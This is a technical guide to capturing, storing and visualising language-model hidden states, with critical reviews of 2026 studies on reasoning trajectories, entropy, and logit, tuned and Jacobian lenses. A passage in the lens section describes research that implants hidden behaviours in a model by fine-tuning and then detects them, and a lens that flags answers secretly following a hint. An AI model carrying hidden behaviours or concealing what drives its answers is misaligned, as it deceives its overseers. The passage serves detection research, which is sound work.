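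For paths through tokens, shuffling the states is usually better than shuffling the steps between them. When states are nearly independent, each step partly reverses the one before, so a path made of shuffled steps would wander much farther than the real one. Shuffling the states leaves the PCA axes and shares of variance unchanged, and can change only measures that depend on order, such as the average distance between successive states.

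Fitting the axes to one half of a path and plotting the other half is a strict test. For example, for a random walk of 1,000 steps of length 1 in 10,000 dimensions, a PCA of the first 500 steps shows a curve about 20 units wide. Over the remaining 500 steps, the walk moves about 22 units in the full space but only about 0.3 units in the plot, because the new steps are almost perpendicular to the plotted plane. Hidden states will move more than this in the plot because they vary much more in some directions than in others, so the steps of the comparison walk should have the same covariance as the real steps. Fitting the axes to other responses also tests whether several responses share the same path.

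### Closed loops through layers

A looped model runs the same stack of blocks several times before it predicts a token. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) followed single tokens through the layers and repetitions of four such models. In PCA plots of individual prompts, the path often settles into a closed loop, where each layer returns the state to the same point on every repetition.

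They checked this in the full space with 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths questions. For each layer, they measured the distance between its state at each repetition and its state at the 128th. Three models approached that final state very quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. The speed matters because any path ends at its own last point. A random walk would still be 71% of its original distance away after 64 of the 128 repetitions.

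Small steps alone would not have shown that the models settle. Ouro's steps also became small, but it never reached a fixed point. Steps of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on keep shrinking, but if they all go in the same direction, the total distance grows without limit.

The most useful control was a set of untrained models with random weights. Most of them also settled when they received the original input again on every repetition, and none settled without it. A closed loop is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned to reason in cycles. In one untrained design, cosine similarity between repetitions suggested that the states had settled, but their length was growing without limit, so each step barely changed their direction. Scaling the states to unit length would have hidden this growth.

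Blayney and colleagues also show that a single path can be unrepresentative. Earlier work on one of the models, Huginn, had plotted tokens whose states keep orbiting instead of settling. In the GSM8K test set, only 0.14% of tokens failed to settle with the long system prompt from that work, and 0.02% without a system prompt.

### Zig-zags and shared directions

In *The Geometry of Thought*, Anderson (2026) recorded last-layer states at every generated token for more than 25,000 responses about law, science, code and maths from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Anderson's coherence measure, the average cosine similarity between successive steps, was between −0.40 and −0.42 in every subject and both models. Anderson calls this a universal oscillation and suggests that attention and MLP components pull in opposite directions.

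A much simpler explanation is that successive states are nearly independent. If the states are independent points with variance σ², the state between two successive steps enters the first with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so the steps' dot product averages −σ². The squared length of each step averages 2σ², which gives an expected cosine of −0.5. With a weak pull from the previous state (α = 0.8 in the formula above), it is exactly −0.4. A random walk would give 0. The measured value therefore mainly suggests that last-layer states change a great deal from token to token. Shuffling the states within each response would have shown this, but the study includes no such control. The suggested mechanism also doesn't match the measurement, because the steps run between tokens, not between the components of a block.

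Another measure, alignment, compares each response's displacement, from the last prompt token to the last generated one, with the average displacement. For legal questions, it rose from 0.72 in the smaller model to 0.94 in the larger. This increase could partly reflect the larger model finishing more of its responses within the 512-token limit. Every prompt ends with the same template token, and finished responses normally end with the same end marker, so any two finished responses would share much of their displacement regardless of their content. Responses that reach the limit end on an arbitrary token. Ending each path just before the end marker and analysing the cut-off responses separately would test this explanation.

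The paper's main claim is that legal reasoning "crystallizes" with scale, because the number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance falls from 501 to 274. These counts come only from the start states, before the model generates anything, so they describe the prompts and not the reasoning. The value 501 also appears for maths in both models, which suggests the program stopped at 500 components.

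The same problem probably affects the reported tenfold "untangling" of legal reasoning, a fall from 9.82 to 0.98 in the ratio of the global number of components to the typical number within a single path. The reported ratios imply exactly 51 components within a path in four of the eight conditions, as if a limit of 50 applied there, but about 280 for law in the larger model. A change of limit between runs would explain most of the drop.

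### Low-dimensional paths

In *Reasoning emerges from constrained inference manifolds in large language models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) recorded the newest token's state at each generation step and treated the sequence at each layer as a path. The intrinsic dimension of these paths fell with depth, often to below ten. By comparison, the intrinsic dimension of the models' vocabulary embeddings was close to the full width of the model. They conclude that reasoning organises itself into low-dimensional shapes.

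The vocabulary embeddings are a weak control because they are not a path, and order alone can make a path look low-dimensional. In a random walk, a state's nearest neighbours come in pairs, one before it and one after. Its 10th neighbour is 5 steps away and its 20th is 10 steps away, at distances of √5 and √10 step lengths. The ratio is 1.41, so the formula from the discussion of layers gives an intrinsic dimension of 2, however many dimensions the walk passes through. An estimator that uses only the two nearest neighbours would give a much higher number, since both are one step away. Running the same estimator on random walks, and on walks with a pull towards the centre, would show how much of the low dimension comes from the model.

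Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a lower dimension does not reliably indicate better reasoning. They combine this dimension with that of the vocabulary embeddings and a measure of how much information the path carries. The combined score ranks models in nearly the same order as benchmarks do, with rank correlations above 0.9. But larger and newer models tend to do better on benchmarks anyway, so the score would need to match benchmark rankings more closely than size or release date does before it could count as a measure of reasoning.

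### States that persist across sentences

In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) compared base models with versions trained to reason, using one hidden state per sentence. They reduced the states with CEBRA, a small network that learns to place neighbouring steps of a response close together and other steps far apart. They then fitted a model that switches between a few modes, each with its own linear rule for predicting the next point. On problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, the base model stayed in one mode for an average of 2.86 sentences, compared with 8.65 for the reasoning model.

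CEBRA pulls neighbouring sentences together, so the method itself might produce long runs. The study checks for this with better controls than the other studies use. One control shuffles the sentences within each response before fitting the modes. The table shows the average run length on GSM8K, in sentences.

| Model | Base, true order | Base, shuffled | Reasoning, true order | Reasoning, shuffled |
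|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 2.16 | 1.32 | 6.12 | 2.14 |
| Qwen-14B | 3.20 | 1.96 | 7.98 | 3.04 |
| Llama-8B | 6.48 | 4.55 | 7.82 | 3.05 |

Shuffling shortens the runs, but the CEBRA network had already learned from the true order, so some of the drop could come from its training. In another control, CEBRA was trained on random pairs of non-neighbouring sentences from the same response, and the reasoning models still stayed in a mode more often than the base models in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. These results make it unlikely that CEBRA alone produces the difference.

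Response length remains a concern because models trained to reason usually write much longer responses, which can contain longer runs. None of the study's four controls matches response length. A simple check would be to compare only the first ten sentences of each response.

Harrasse and colleagues also trained CEBRA on GSM8K alone and applied it to other datasets. The tables of switching probabilities had a similarity of at least 0.85 across GSM8K, SVAMP (another set of maths problems) and MMLU-Pro (a broad knowledge test). But with four modes, two models that each stay in the same mode 80% of the time would score at least 0.80 even if they always switched to different modes from each other. Better evidence of transfer is that rules fitted on one of these datasets predicted the paths in another better than a single linear rule did.

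The case for CEBRA over PCA is weaker. With PCA, the modes changed more often, but the difference between base and reasoning models remained, and predictions were sometimes about as good. CEBRA's training also partly rewards longer runs in the same mode. The paper's mathematical argument gives a condition under which CEBRA should predict better, but it compares upper bounds on the error, and a smaller bound does not guarantee a smaller error. The paper reports that the condition held in 16 of 24 cases for reasoning models and 4 of 16 for base models, but another passage says it always held. PCA also suits plots better because it is not trained to make successive points look close.

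They also tried to show that the modes affect the model's answers. They nudged a base model's hidden states, as it generated, towards the transitions found in the reasoning model. The base model then solved between 22% and 60% of problems it had failed in all eight earlier attempts. But they had selected the problems for those failures, so eight new attempts without nudging would probably have solved some of them too. The effect of the nudging is the difference between the success rates with and without it, and the paper reports only the rate with nudging.

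## What to record with each hidden state, and what it costs to store

A researcher needs to know where each hidden state came from to match responses for length, drop first tokens or colour points by source. The vectors don't show this, so the file has to include it too. These extra fields take up very little space compared with the states, and leaving one out may mean running the model again.

### A record for one point

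The record for the hidden state of "cat" in "The cat sat on the", taken after block 6 of GPT-2, would include an identifier for the text, token ID 3797, the string " cat", position 1 and the capture point "block 6, after the MLP". The string includes the leading space because GPT-2 has separate tokens for "cat" with and without it.

| Field | Question it answers | Confound it exposes as a colour |
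|---|---|---|
| Text ID and source | Which points come from the same text or dataset? | A "topic" cluster that is really one document |
| Token ID and string | Which word or fragment is this? | Groups that share only a punctuation mark |
| Position and text length | How much text came before? | Prompts that separate by length |
| Layer and capture point | Which stage of processing is this? | Groups that differ only in depth |
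| Vector length | Is this state extreme? | An axis that only sets massive activations apart |
| Labels and their origin | Do the groups match the concept? | Labels that someone derived from the same states |
| Model and tokenizer version | Are two files comparable? | A gap between versions that looks like a gap between texts |
| Prompt template | What surrounded the text? | Groups that differ only in format |
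| Sampling settings and seed | How did the model generate this text? | Conditions that differ in randomness |

Sampling settings control how a model picks each token when it generates text. Temperature divides the logits before they become probabilities, so values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p.

Colour doesn't affect the layout of a projection, so a researcher can draw the same plot once for each field, coloured by that field. Some fields have too many values to give each its own colour. With a thousand texts, for example, it works better to colour ten and leave the rest grey.

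### Entropy, surprisal and margin

Other useful fields come from the model's prediction. Suppose that after "The cat" a model gives "is" a probability of 0.5, "sat" 0.25, and "was" and "ran" 0.125 each, and that the text continues with "sat".

| Quantity | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the next token | −log₂ p(next) | 2 bits |
| Entropy | −Σ p log₂ p | 1.75 bits |
| Top-two margin | p₁ − p₂ | 0.25 |
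| Top-k logits | The k highest logits, with their token IDs | "is" leads "sat" by ln 2 = 0.69 |

Entropy is the average surprisal over the model's predicted distribution. For tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 bits, the same uncertainty as a choice among 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4 equally likely tokens. Surprisal depends on which token comes next in the text, so it can be high even when entropy is low. The margin is small whenever the top two tokens have similar probabilities, so two tokens at 0.5 each give a margin of 0 but an entropy of only 1 bit. The top-k logits show which tokens the model ranked highest, and the top token is a good variable for colouring points from the last layers.

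*LogitScope* (Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca, 2026) presents software that computes most of these quantities for any model in the Hugging Face library. The software uses natural logarithms, so its entropies are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). In the paper's example, a model with 135 million parameters had an average entropy of 1.70 nats on the preamble of the US Declaration of Independence and 6.33 nats on the same text with the word order reversed.

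The original had a perplexity of 11.75, or an average surprisal of 2.46 nats. If the model's probabilities had matched the text, the average surprisal would have been close to the average entropy, which was 1.70 nats. The model was therefore overconfident on this passage, and colouring by entropy alone would not have shown this.

LogitScope also computes varentropy, the variance of surprisal across the possible next tokens. Ahmed and colleagues say that high entropy together with high varentropy means the model is split between distinct options. This is doubtful, because the clearest such split is two tokens with probability 0.5 each. Their varentropy is 0, since both have the same surprisal. High entropy and high varentropy together are more typical of one likely token with a long tail of unlikely alternatives. For example, if one token has probability 0.5 and 1,024 others share the rest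 equally, the entropy is 6 bits and the varentropy is 25.

They also suggest using these measures to find hallucinations, but present no test of this. They acknowledge that a model can be confidently wrong.

### The state at one token predicts the next

The prediction for "sat" comes from the hidden state at "cat", so the entropy of 1.75 bits and the surprisal of 2 bits belong to the point for "cat", even though "sat" is the surprising word. Software may store them under "sat" instead. In LogitScope's formulas, distribution t is the prediction for token t given the tokens before it, so joining its output to hidden states by token number would attach every value to the point one token too late.

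This mistake is hard to spot because the plot still looks reasonable. Models are often uncertain after "the", since many nouns can follow, so entropy should be high at the points for "the". If the values shift by one token, the high values appear at the nouns instead, and a reader might conclude that the model has difficulty with nouns.

Storing surprisal in two fields prevents the confusion. One holds the surprisal of the token itself, computed from the previous state, and the other holds the surprisal of the next token. The first token of a text has no value in the first field, and the last token has none in the second.

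A researcher can check the alignment by taking a last-layer state, applying the final norm and the unembedding matrix, and comparing the top token with the recorded one. If the model generated the text by always choosing its most likely token, the top token must also be the next token in the text.

### Why entropy comes before the cut to top k

Llama 3.1's vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so researchers often keep only the 20 or 100 highest logits. Entropy computed from only these logits is too low. In the example, keeping only "is" and "sat" and rescaling their probabilities to 0.667 and 0.333 lowers the entropy from 1.75 to 0.92 bits.

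The size of the error also depends on how the missing probability is distributed. Suppose "is" and "sat" keep their probabilities, but 1,024 other tokens share the remaining quarter equally. The full entropy is then 4 bits, while the entropy of the top two is still 0.92 bits. Colouring points by the top-two entropy would therefore give the same colour to points with very different uncertainty.

It also helps to save log Σ eᶻ, the natural log of the sum of eᶻ over the whole vocabulary. A token with logit z has probability e^(z − log Σ eᶻ), so this number and the saved logits give the exact probabilities of the top k tokens. The surprisal of the next token needs its own field because that token may fall outside the top k.

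Temperature also changes entropy. At a temperature of 0.5, the four probabilities become 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy falls to 1.19 bits. Entropy from the unmodified logits is better for colouring hidden states, because temperature applies only after the model has computed the state.

### When entropy reflects the training targets

High entropy doesn't always mean that a model is unsure. In *A\*-Thought-V2*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a model to shorten its written reasoning by replacing some steps with vectors. To choose the steps, they project the question, each step and the solution onto three principal components, then measure the angle between each step's movement and the straight line from question to solution. In the main version, steps within 90° remain as text. Each other step becomes a latent token, whose input during training is the average embedding of the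 words in that step.

The training target for a latent token is a mixture of all the tokens in the replaced step, rather than the one correct next token used for an ordinary token. If a step has 16 different tokens, each gets a target probability of 1/16, and a model that reproduces this perfectly has an entropy of 4 bits at that position, no matter how much probability it puts on one solution.

Entropy was higher at latent tokens than at text tokens in both models that Xu and colleagues trained. They attribute this mainly to the broader targets, so higher entropy does not necessarily mean that the model is weighing alternatives. In a projection of both kinds of token, colouring by entropy would mostly show which points are latent. The record therefore needs a field for token type, so that researchers can compare entropies within each type.

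In their PCA plot, the latent tokens form a compact cluster apart from the text tokens. They suggest that the latent tokens encode structured, compressed reasoning. But at these positions the model receives its own previous last-layer state as input instead of a word's embedding, and its training target is also different. Either difference could produce the separation, regardless of what the latent tokens encode.

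The projected angles mattered less than the mixed targets. On a 2024 maths competition with 30 problems, each attempted four times, the larger model scored 96.7% with steps chosen by angle and 94.2% with steps chosen at random, a difference of 3 answers out of 120. Without the mixed targets, accuracy fell to 76.7%. Choosing by angle also made responses about 8% shorter on average over three such competitions.

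### Reading an intermediate layer as words

The quantities above describe the prediction after the last block. A lens gives comparable information for a state in the middle of a model by mapping it to scores for vocabulary tokens. The oldest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It treats a state h from any layer as if it came from the last one:

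softmax(W_U · Norm(h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix, Norm is the final norm, and softmax turns logits into probabilities.

Researchers usually show the result as a grid of layers and token positions, with the top word and one number in each cell. The number can be the word's probability, its rank or the entropy, according to *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts. An early example, *Finding the Words to Say*, shows how the word GPT2-XL eventually wrote ranked at each of the model's 48 layers. *PatchLens* cautions that later layers may overwrite the top word at layer 10, and that information the model uses may never appear as a top word.

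The logit lens decodes every layer as if it stored each concept along the same direction as the last layer. Suppose a middle layer stores "spider" along dimension 1 and later layers move it to dimension 2. If the unembedding matrix maps dimension 1 to "table" and dimension 2 to "spider", the logit lens decodes the middle layer's state (1, 0) as "table". *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites earlier findings that the logit lens is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

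Two later lenses correct for such changes.

| Lens | Step before the final norm | What fitting requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Nothing | Assumes all layers use the same directions |
| Tuned lens | A learned linear map plus a constant, for each layer | Training to match the model's final predictions | May show a later conclusion instead of the current content |
| Jacobian lens | An average Jacobian matrix for each layer | Many backward passes over sample texts | Noisy in early layers |

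*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens. The lens is trained to predict what usually appears at the last layer given an earlier hidden state, so its output can include concepts that the model has not yet computed. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* gives the example of a middle layer that represents basketball. Later layers often compute related concepts, and a lens trained on final outputs will tend to include those too.

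Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a table of how strongly each output number responds to a tiny change in each input number. For layer ℓ, the lens uses

J = average of ∂h(last layer, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)

over a thousand prompts, all positions t, and all positions t′ from t onward. It then computes softmax(W_U · Norm(Jh)). In the spider example, J has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which decodes correctly as "spider".

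Because J averages over later positions, the lens shows what a state inclines the model to say at some point, not necessarily next. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five while introspecting, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" in the middle layers, although neither word was in the prompt or the response. In the last few layers it showed the next token. *Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to study how models recognise danger, warns against reading the lens output as a next-token prediction. The entropy of the lens output should therefore have a separate column from the entropy of the model's own next-token distribution.

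The output is also hard to interpret in roughly the first third of the model, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the lens or the model causes this. They also can't make sense of the top words at some later positions. Like the other two lenses, this one outputs only single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words and other concepts may not appear at all.

Independent tests of the Jacobian lens have given mixed results. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a post by a self-described beginner, found that the logit lens recovered the next token better in all 11 layers tested of the smallest GPT-2. Testing next-token recovery favours the logit lens, but the Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the following five tokens. The post used at most 150 text sequences for fitting, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so the result may not hold for larger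 models. Skipping the first 32 positions during fitting improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers from 8,320 to 408. A likely reason is that the first tokens have extreme values. Anthropic's code skips the first 16 positions by default.

The post also shows that a lens can score well by always favouring common tokens. One altered version beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers, but its top-ranked token was always one of the same nine filler tokens. Reading a sample of the decoded words before using them as labels would catch this.

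The evidence for the Jacobian lens is stronger in larger models. Petrowitsch and colleagues fine-tuned hidden behaviours into versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then tried to identify those behaviours by decoding the directions in which the weights had changed from the original. A refined version of the lens, which averages separately over eight groups of similar states, ranked a word for the hidden behaviour in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. The ordinary Jacobian lens produced the same unrelated words in many layers.

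A commenter on the review tested the lens as a detector of answers that secretly follow a hint. It scored 0.746, compared with 0.690 for a baseline that used only word counts. Much of the signal may therefore be visible in the text, as with the evaluation prompts discussed earlier.

Fitting a Jacobian lens takes one backward pass per hidden-state dimension for every prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 4,096 passes per prompt, though software can batch them. Each layer's matrix takes up 34 MB in 16-bit numbers, and reading a state with the lens requires only one extra matrix multiplication. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* offers fitted lenses for open models.

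A lens has to match the version of the model it is used on. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of AI agents that give in to a majority, found that the available Gemma lens had been fitted to the base model, so it fitted a new one to the instruction-tuned version for its main results. Readers couldn't detect such a mismatch from a record that lists the model only as "Gemma". Any words produced with a lens also need to be stored with the lens's version.

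### InTraVisTo: a word in every cell

*InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025) is an interactive version of the grid of decoded words. Users can colour each cell by probability or entropy, and decode the attention and MLP outputs as well as the residual stream. Each column runs from the current token at the bottom to the predicted next token at the top, which makes the one-token offset between input and prediction visible.

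In Llama and Mistral, the matrix that turns tokens into embeddings differs from the one that produces logits. InTraVisTo blends the two according to depth. For layer l of L, with both matrices in the same shape,

W(l) = (1 − l/L) · W_in + (l/L) · W_out

At layer 8 of 32, the decoder is a weighted average of the input matrix (three quarters) and the output matrix (one quarter). Blending the matrices needs no training, but the model never uses such a blend, so a word decoded from the middle layers may come from the blending.

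In an example from Brunello and colleagues, Mistral 7B had to reverse the digits 13843234 and wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the position of the first wrong digit, the MLP output in the fourth-last layer decoded to the correct "8". They inferred that the model probably computed the right digit but failed to carry it through to the output. When they replaced part of a hidden state with the vector for "8", the model wrote that digit correctly but added an extra 3 at the end of the number.

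Neither observation shows what caused the error. Every MLP output decodes to some token, so one "8" among 32 layers could be a coincidence. Inserting the vector for "8" would make the model more likely to output "8" whatever had gone wrong.

### Descriptions in sentences

Points can also have longer labels, such as written descriptions of their hidden states. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy describes a hidden state in words, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. The rebuilt states capture 60% to 80% of the variance in the original states.

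These descriptions can contain false details, such as the name of a king whom a text about a historical dynasty never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Before the joint training, the two models learn from summaries of the preceding text, and this initial training alone captures 30% to 40% of the variance. A description may therefore repeat much of what a reader could learn from the text.

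Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions for several open models. Describing every point would take a lot of compute, so it makes more sense to describe a few dozen points from each visible cluster and from the space between clusters. The wording varies from run to run, so comparing several descriptions of each point would show which claims are stable. The method first scales every state to unit length, so the descriptions cannot reflect the vector's original length.

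### Capturing during generation or afterwards

A researcher can save hidden states while a model writes, or run the finished text through the model again and save them then. In a causal model, both methods should give the same states, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. The second method is usually simpler and faster, since the model processes all the tokens at once. It also lets researchers collect layers they didn't save the first time.

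If only the text is saved, the second run may use different tokens, because the same string can be split in more than one way. A model might generate "unhappy" as "un" and "happy", while the tokenizer encodes the finished word as a single token. Saving the token IDs avoids this. The second run must also use the full prompt, including the template, and repeat any changes made to the model's hidden states in the first run.

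In A*-Thought-V2, the text contains only a placeholder for each latent token. If a researcher reruns the model on that text, it uses the placeholder's embedding instead of the original vector, and the hidden states from there on will be wrong. For models like this, the researcher has to save either the hidden states during the original run or the vectors that the model received as input.

The two methods also differ at the last token of a response. The model usually stops generating without processing that token, so only a second run produces a hidden state for it. The runs also add numbers in a different order, which causes small rounding differences. These are rarely visible in a plot but can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied.

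The last layer's vectors also depend on the software. Hugging Face returns them after the final norm, whereas the *Hidden State Extraction* feature of vLLM (a program for running models quickly) returns them without that norm. If a plot mixes the two, its points could separate by software. According to Project DMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, vLLM saves the token IDs with the states.

### Storage for Llama 3.1 8B

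Llama 3.1 8B has 32 blocks, and its hidden states have 4,096 dimensions. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, so one hidden state takes 8,192 bytes, or about 8 KB. Storing the embedding and the state after each block takes 33 times as much, about 270 KB per token.

| Saved for each token | Per token | Per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Token ID | 4 bytes | 4 MB |
| Entropy, surprisal, log Σ eᶻ and vector length (32-bit) | 16 bytes | 16 MB |
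| Top 20 logits (32-bit) with token IDs | 160 bytes | 160 MB |
| One layer | 8 KB | 8.2 GB |
| Full logits | 257 KB | 257 GB |
| Embedding and all 32 blocks | 270 KB | 270 GB |
| All six capture points in every block | 1.57 MB | 1.57 TB |

Full logits are rarely worth saving, because you can recompute them from the last-layer state and the unembedding matrix. For each token, the states after every block take up more than 60,000 times as much space as the token ID, so when a model is easy to run, it is often more efficient to keep the token IDs and recompute other layers when needed.

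Fields that are the same for a whole text, such as the template and model version, need saving only once per text.

### Numeric precision

Of the two common 16-bit formats, float16 has finer steps but can't store values above 65,504, while bfloat16 has coarser steps but almost the same range as 32-bit numbers. The largest activation that Sun and colleagues found in Llama 2 7B was 2,622. Near that value, neighbouring numbers are 2 apart in float16 and 16 apart in bfloat16.

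Rounding of this size hardly affects a plot, but 16-bit numbers can cause errors in calculations. The square of 256 exceeds the float16 limit, so the length of a vector with massive activations can come out as infinite. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 values are 0.125 apart, so if two tokens' logits in that range differ by 0.05, the margin may come out as 0. Converting to 32-bit numbers before computing lengths, logits and entropies avoids both problems.

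Subtracting successive residual stream states to recover a component's output is less reliable at low precision. If a dimension holds 2,624 in bfloat16 and an MLP adds 5, the sum rounds back to 2,624 and the subtraction gives 0. Recording component outputs directly is safer. In the replication on GPT-2, checking a Jacobian numerically required 64-bit numbers, because at 32 bits the large values in the late layers obscured the tiny changes being measured.

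The precision of the model's weights also belongs in the record, because it changes the computation that produces the hidden states. The InTraVisTo example used Mistral with 4-bit weights, so its states may differ from those of the full-precision model.

### Saving fewer states or fewer dimensions

Randomly sampling 10,000 tokens from a million reduces hidden-state storage from 270 GB to 2.7 GB. To study paths through generated text, the researcher has to sample whole responses instead of individual tokens. The small fields take up so little space that the researcher can save them for every token and later check whether the sample resembles the rest.

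Rare tokens may need a higher sampling rate. If one token in a thousand has massive activations, a random sample of 10,000 tokens contains only about ten of them. A researcher who oversamples these tokens should record the sampling rate, because the tokens will otherwise look more common than they are.

PCA can also shrink each state before storage. Ning and colleagues kept 512 of LLaMa's 4,096 dimensions, which reduced each vector to an eighth of its size, and they say this has minimal impact on results. Capturing 131,072 tokens at six points in each of 32 blocks produces about 25 million vectors. In 16-bit numbers, these would take 206 GB at full width and 26 GB after the reduction.

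Whether 512 dimensions are enough depends on the research question. In the hidden Markov study described earlier, 64 to 128 components were enough to recover the information. Excluding the doubtful counts of 501, Anderson needed 235 to 274 components to explain 95% of the variance in some conditions. Massive activations inflate the explained variance, so it should be calculated from ordinary tokens alone.

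The researcher has to apply the same reduction to all layers to compare them later. The file also needs the 512 components and any mean the researcher subtracted, so that others can reduce new states in the same way. The researcher should compute lens readings and logits from the full states, before the reduction.

Recording each vector's original length makes it possible to calculate how much the reduction dropped. With an uncentred PCA, if a state has length 10 and its reduced version has length 9.9, the missing part has length √(100 − 98.01) ≈ 1.41. States with an unusually large missing part have the least reliable positions in later plots.

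## How to check that a visible pattern is real

Suppose a plot of hidden states puts questions on one side and statements on the other. Calling this pattern real could mean that questions and statements are also far apart in the full hidden-state space, that they would also separate in a new set of texts, or that the model uses the difference to predict the next token. These claims need different tests, because a pattern can exist in the full space but disappear with new texts, or hold for every text but have no effect on what the model writes.

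### How many neighbours survive

The most common check on a whole plot is to measure the share of each state's nearest neighbours that it preserves. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of one state are A, B, C, D and E in the full space, and A, B, C, F and G in the plot. Three of the five are the same, so the share is 0.6. The plot's score, Q, is the average share over all states.

With k neighbours and n states, a random layout scores k/(n − 1) on average. For k = 5 that is 0.5 with 11 states and 0.005 with 1,001, so a score of 0.6 is unimpressive in the first case and very good in the second. de Bodt and colleagues correct for this with

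R = ((n − 1)Q − k)/(n − 1 − k)

which is 0 at chance level and 1 for a perfect match. A Q of 0.6 gives an R of 0.2 with 11 states and about 0.6 with 1,001.

One paper that plots Wikipedia paragraphs reports the share of each paragraph's 10 nearest neighbours that the plot preserves, and the correlation between distances in the full space and in the plot.

| Method | Neighbours preserved | Correlation of distances |
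|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| Metric MDS | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| t-SNE | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| UMAP | 0.08 | 0.23 |

UMAP's 8% is low but far above chance, which is about 0.002% among 485,859 paragraphs. Most of the wrong neighbours are probably paragraphs on the same topic, which would explain why topics still form clusters. It makes sense to match k, the number of neighbours compared, to the size of the pattern. For a visible cluster of 1,000 states, the share of 500 neighbours preserved is more informative than the share of 10.

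Nobody knows the best possible score for a given dataset, so these measures are better for comparing plots than for judging whether one plot is good enough. Colouring each point by its own share is often more useful, because it shows which regions of the plot are unreliable.

### Looking for the groups in the full space

A researcher can compute the silhouette score from full-space distances, but a high score doesn't prove that there is a gap between groups. If points spread evenly along a line and someone cuts it in the middle, the two halves score about 0.63. Drawing a boundary around a group in a plot can also produce a high score without a gap, since the boundary itself creates some separation.

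A more direct test is to find the two group centres in the full space using half of the texts, then project the states from the other half onto the line between them. If few states fall near the middle of that line, the gap is real.

Sometimes the opposite problem occurs, and groups that a researcher expected don't appear. van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, look for the cause in the neighbour graph that t-SNE or UMAP builds before it places any points. They compute two scores for each state:

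precision = weight of links to states with the same label / weight of all links

recall = T/(T + αM + (1 − α)U)

T is the number of same-label states directly linked to this one, and M is the number that aren't. U is the number that can't be reached from this state even through a chain of same-label states. A perfect score requires a direct link to every other state with the same label when α = 1, but only a chain to each of them when α = 0.

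For example, if a state has three links to its own group, with weights 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and one link of weight 0.2 to another group, its precision is 1.8/2.0 = 0.9. If the group has six other members, three linked directly to it, two reachable only through a chain of links and one unreachable, the state's recall is 3/6 = 0.5 for α = 1 and 3/4 = 0.75 for α = 0.

One test of this used three well-separated clusters of 50 points each. At a t-SNE perplexity of 2, precision was perfect but recall was very low, and the plot broke each cluster into fragments. At a perplexity of 68, all the scores were perfect. At 149, precision fell to 0.37, close to the 0.33 that random links would give.

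The scores can also reveal errors in the layout. In a UMAP plot of 19,029 nerve fibres from brain scans, one class appeared to be split in two by another. The split class had high recall, so the graph connected its two parts, and a second run with the same settings kept them together, which showed that the split was an artefact. A different class was fragmented because it had too few links. No single t-SNE perplexity suited all eight classes, because the settings that joined this class merged others.

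van der Hoorn and colleagues also use the scores to choose the perplexity, which favours whatever grouping the researcher expected. This is reasonable for making a plot, but evidence for the grouping then has to come from other texts. The scores are also limited to the graph, and very different datasets can have the same t-SNE similarities, so high precision doesn't mean that groups are far apart.

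### Repeated runs and changed settings

Running t-SNE or UMAP several times shows which features of a plot depend on the algorithm's random choices. Nylund, Correll and Padilla ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets (*Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, 2026). After aligning the runs, they found that stability varied greatly between datasets. In a dataset made of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed between runs.

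They recommend plotting each point at its median position over the aligned runs. They prefer the median to the mean because if a point alternates between two clusters, its mean would fall in the empty space between them. They add that the median always comes from one of the runs, but this isn't always true if it is computed separately for each coordinate. For example, a point with positions (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1) has the median (1, 1), which is not its position in any run. Drawing an ellipse around each point to show its spread over the runs makes such cases visible.

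Nylund and colleagues also warn that a projection can be stable while fitting noise. They drew points from a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution, which has no clusters. The UMAP plot showed dense and sparse areas that the distribution doesn't have, and the median of 1,000 runs looked almost identical to a single run. Every run uses the same sample, so any chance clumps in it are there each time.

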